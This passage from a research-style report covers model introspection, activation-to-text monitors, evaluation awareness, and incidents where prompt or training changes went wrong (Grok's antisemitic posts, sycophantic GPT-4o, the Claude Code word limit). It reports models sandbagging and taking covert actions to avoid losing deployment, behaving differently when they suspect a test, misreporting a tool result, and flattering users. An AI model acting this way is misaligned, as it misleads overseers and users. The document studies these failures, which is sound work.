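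In this experiment, a yes gives an interrogator much stronger evidence than a no. Suppose researchers inject a word in half of the trials, and the model reports a fifth of the injections and never reports one that didn't happen. A yes then raises the probability of an injection from 50% to 100%, while a no lowers it only to 44%.

The low rate of false alarms doesn't hold for every model or question. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and so did models without post-training. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", its answer was yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 responses with an injection suggested that the model had detected the injected word. Most interviewers would ask something closer to this open question,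 and a yes to it is weak evidence that the model has detected anything unusual.

Even a successful report can include made-up details. In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind, replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected "bread" into its earlier activity, the model more often claimed the word as its own, so the claim depended on a real internal state, but the reason it gave for choosing the word was made up.

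In the injection experiments, the models sometimes reported emotional reactions, which the design could not test. Questions about a model's welfare depend on such reports, and a 20% success rate at naming a planted word doesn't show that a model's statements about its feelings are true.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on large open models. These models could also detect that something was wrong, but they often couldn't reliably identify it. A model's report that something unusual happened may therefore be more trustworthy than the details it gives, though interrogators usually want the details.

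### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach is to translate the model's internal activity into words without relying on its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this with two further models, both made from copies of the one under study. The first receives a snapshot of internal activity, h, and writes a description of it, z. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error:

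‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the first model learns to include it. The finished tools reconstructed 60% to 80% of the variation in activity.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true. A substantial share of their claims are false, and further training did not reduce that share. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text the model had read, and they can't look up whether a description of its reasoning is correct.

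Researchers can test whether a description identifies something that affects the model's behaviour. In the odd-number example, the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activity mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity at one point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the change had more effect than a random one. This is good evidence that the reward influenced the answer, although the model had never mentioned it.

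The tool can also suggest a more innocent explanation for an apparent lie. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a program to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the program to return 492. The model misreported the program's result as 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before running the program and relied on that. A separate method for tracing the model's computation also found this earlier answer. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

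Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on its deployed models on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for these tools is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. But Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are most useful for suggesting an explanation that someone then checks another way.

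### Predicting behaviour when the model recognises a test

Earlier experiments that Lindsey cites found that models can predict their own behaviour to some extent. Few businesses would rely on that when they can give the assistant a difficult request and watch what it does. But a model may recognise the request as a test. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's then-newest Claude model had told its testers it thought they were testing it.

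Suppose the assistant breaks its refund limit in 8% of conversations that it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If a share a of the test conversations arouse suspicion, the test will measure:

(1 − a) × 8% + a × 0%

If the model suspects a test in three quarters of the conversations, the measured rate is 2%, a quarter of the rate customers would encounter. The tester could exclude those conversations if the model always stated its suspicion, but any in which it didn't would stay in the results and keep the measured rate too low.

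Researchers have directly changed models' awareness of being tested. The Decoder describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing signs of test awareness from a model's reasoning raised the rate of covert actions, and adding them lowered it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on LessWrong, reports that subtracting the pattern of internal activity associated with being evaluated raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment from 0% to 8%. Such a subtraction may alter other things too, so the 8% is not a precise estimate of ordinary behaviour, but it is a good reason to distrust the 0%.

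Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text tool to look for suspicions that a model didn't state. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the tool's description of its activity included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder reports that in ten of 16 evaluations of safety and ability, the tool found signs of test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, while stated awareness was close to zero in most evaluations.

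Five percent seems a low threshold, because the researchers examined 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if a single description suggested test awareness. One false flag per 1,000 descriptions would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. For comparison, they ran the tool on 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude for programming. It flagged two, and both conversations were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic also lowered the measured awareness. Nobody can check these results against what the model "really" believed, but they moved in the expected direction each time.

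Evaluators have had to lower their confidence as a result. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 forum summary, reports that evaluation awareness was METR's main concern with Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. When asked whether it agreed that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals, METR answered "Uncertain". Meta's Muse Spark stated suspicions that it was being evaluated more often than any other model Apollo Research had tested. Its reasoning named Apollo and METR and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but the model still took covert actions and sandbagged to avoid losing its deployment.

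Muse Spark's behaviour shows that recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the situation described to the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This awareness can make models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

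OpenAI found that surprising, and its experiments suggest that the result depends partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose. A model that interprets a warning as an obstacle in a test of skill might try to get past it, while one that interprets it as a test of obedience would stop. Models that did better on OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help a company choose between two models even if it gave the wrong failure rate for both.

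Testers can estimate failure rates more accurately by making tests resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* simulates the conversations a model will have after release. Models showed signs of test awareness about as often in the simulation as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation's forecasts were more accurate than rates from earlier real use in eight of 11 categories, and more accurate than results from deliberately difficult prompts in all four categories compared.

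Those are small numbers, and chance alone would produce at least eight wins out of 11 about 11% of the time. A simulation of ordinary use will also contain few of the rare situations where a failure could do the most damage. Testers still have to construct those situations, and OpenAI finds that its models are getting better at spotting the inconsistencies that show a scene is constructed.

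## What prompt changes did in deployed systems

Simulated conversations can only approximate what happens when a company changes the instructions of a product that millions of people use. Occasionally such a change goes wrong in public, and the company explains what it changed and what followed. These cases are natural experiments, because people can compare the product's behaviour before and after the change.

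### Grok in May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. xAI said someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Grok then began to bring up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. These included a video of a cat drinking water and a question about SpongeBob SquarePants, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

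xAI reversed the change. Its statement, which IT-Online quotes, says that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

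xAI did not say who made the edit or publish its wording. Gizmodo suspected Musk but admitted that it had no proof. Without the wording, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new text told Grok to raise the subject everywhere or the model applied a narrower instruction too broadly. The second seems more likely, since replies about cats made the edit very easy to notice.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts an earlier incident, in February, when X users discovered that a prompt edit had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for that edit too.

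### Three lines out of eleven

On Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt, including an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time the next day, a separate software update started adding a set of old instructions to the prompt. xAI later listed 11 of them, totalling fewer than 200 words. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI took Grok offline on X.

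To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what each one did. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines xAI blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

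None of the three lines mentions Hitler, Jews or any political position. Matching a thread's tone is harmless when the thread is about football, but it produces extremist writing when the thread is full of extremists. xAI concluded that the lines had made Grok prioritize engaging the user over its other values and echo any hate speech already in the thread. It deleted the old instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered the replies, to check that the problem was gone.

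This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. That fits xAI's account that the line came from old code, but it also means outsiders could not have spotted the problem by reading the published prompt. More importantly, Grok had repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood before xAI published the 6 July lines and before the faulty update, so the three blamed lines can't have caused those replies. They probably made an existing tendency much worse, and the "politically incorrect" line may have contributed. xAI's ablations could separate the effects of the two edits, but xAI published only its conclusions.

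### Running Grok's old prompts again

The New York Times came closer to a controlled experiment. Its reporters ran Grok with system prompts that xAI had used at different times, through the service for software developers, and asked it 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports, for example, that Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the prompt from May, but answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents when given the one from 6 July.

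By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. But answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the leftward shifts went against his stated aim. Some of the movement in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs. A version of Grok for businesses, without these editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant.

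Not every change to a deployed system is publicly documented. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far Grok 4 endorsed ethnonationalist pseudoscience in response to one prompt. On the website in October 2025, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75. The average on the developer service was 24.8 both times, so the model probably hadn't changed. xAI documented no change to the website.

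### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In this case the cause was training. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for responses that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

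As a stopgap, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and says this quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave no figures for the prompt edit's effect on its own.

Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, set the leaked old and new instructions side by side. The old one included "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had just blamed the original system message for unintended effects, but OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction wasn't the cause. Other observers reported that it had been there for much longer.

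The phrase closely resembles the line about tone that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour two months later. Reading a prompt can suggest which line caused a behaviour, but only testing the same model with and without that line can show whether it did.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. This was weak reassurance, because people often like being agreed with and the model had been trained partly to win their approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off, which the evaluations and trial hadn't shown. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

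### A word limit in Claude Code

A year later, Anthropic had trouble with a more ordinary instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". The prompt also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the prompt for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it had chosen, and released it with the new model on 16 April 2026.

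Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the line limiting words caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the line, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt code quality. It also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so the word limit may well have reduced useful reasoning.

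The word limit can explain only a small part of the complaints. Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning from 4 March to 7 April, and from 26 March to 10 April a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Both problems ended before the word limit was added. InfoQ (2026) also reports that a Reddit user still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic's announcement, so the limit's end date is less certain than it looks.

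A small loss of quality is hard to detect. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a team testing each version on separate tasks would need about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Even if the team used the same tasks for both versions, it would usually miss the drop with only a few dozen.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce a model's ability. It will also apply instructions written for one model only to that model. The word limit was meant for Opus 4.7 but also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

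### Instructions that grow

Published prompts show how instructions become longer and more specific after failures. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found in May 2025 that xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major AI companies to publish theirs. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok's prompt at that time told it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. On 6 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the prompt used a week later, extends this instruction to users of X. The line about politically incorrect claims was also longer and now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

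The same copy instructs Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, even if search results are about Grok. Earlier, when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the joke about MechaHitler. When people asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion, although The Decoder notes that nothing in its official prompt told it to. xAI dealt with both problems by changing the prompt again. Willison (2025) quotes an addition requiring responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

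Each new rule may be sensible, but the experiments on wording showed that models follow rules less reliably when given many at once. Deleting a rule is also safe only if someone remembers why it is there.

### Prompt edits in public code

Most prompts belong to much smaller products. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected 57,500 different prompts from public code on GitHub, all written to run inside software rather than in a chat. An earlier study, *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), traced 1,262 changes made to such prompts up to August 2024 in 243 fairly popular, actively maintained projects.

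Additions made up 30% of the edits and removals 9%, so these prompts were growing too. Of the edits to particular parts of a prompt, 60% were to detailed instructions and constraints, and only 3% were to the role assigned to the model. Developers seem to have been right to focus on instructions, since personas do little for accuracy.

Developers often left prompt changes undocumented. Programmers attach a short message describing each set of changes they save, but only 204 of 931 such messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those said little more than "Tweak prompts". Only 62, or about one in 15, gave any specific information about the prompt change. Most of the edits came with new features, so some developers probably described the feature and didn't think to mention the prompt. Anyone who later wants to know why a line is in the prompt will still have trouble finding out.

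The researchers had a language model compare the old and new versions of each prompt to look for contradictions. It flagged 205 edits, and the researchers confirmed contradictions in 15, about 1% of all the edits studied. One prompt asked for chapters that were "not short", and its developer later added "Keep it short!" Another developer changed an instruction from buying films to watching them but left the action label as "BUY". The true number may be higher, because the researchers reviewed only the edits the model flagged.

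Prompt testing was rare too. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 toolkits for building AI agents and 439 applications. Prompts appeared in about 1% of the tests, while more than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts such as tools and workflows. The study covered unit tests, which check small pieces of code, so a team that evaluates its prompts separately would wrongly appear to neglect them. Still, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) also found that conventional tests dominate and that tests for agent-specific problems are much less systematic.

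Some useful prompt tests don't involve a model. One project in that study checks that its software starts each prompt with a fixed header and keeps the text from the system, files and user in the right order. The July fault at xAI was in the software that put the prompt together, so a similar check could have caught the old instructions before Grok posted anything.

Public post-mortems can't show how often prompt edits work, since companies rarely write one about an edit that went well. There may be hundreds of uneventful edits for every failure like MechaHitler. Tafreshipour and colleagues avoided some of this bias by starting from edits rather than failures. They found 101 projects with documented prompt changes and tried to run the old and new versions, but only seven had suitable test cases or example inputs. In four, the responses changed as the developer had intended. In two they stayed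 the same, even though the developer of one had added examples to the prompt, and in one they changed in an unintended way. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%.
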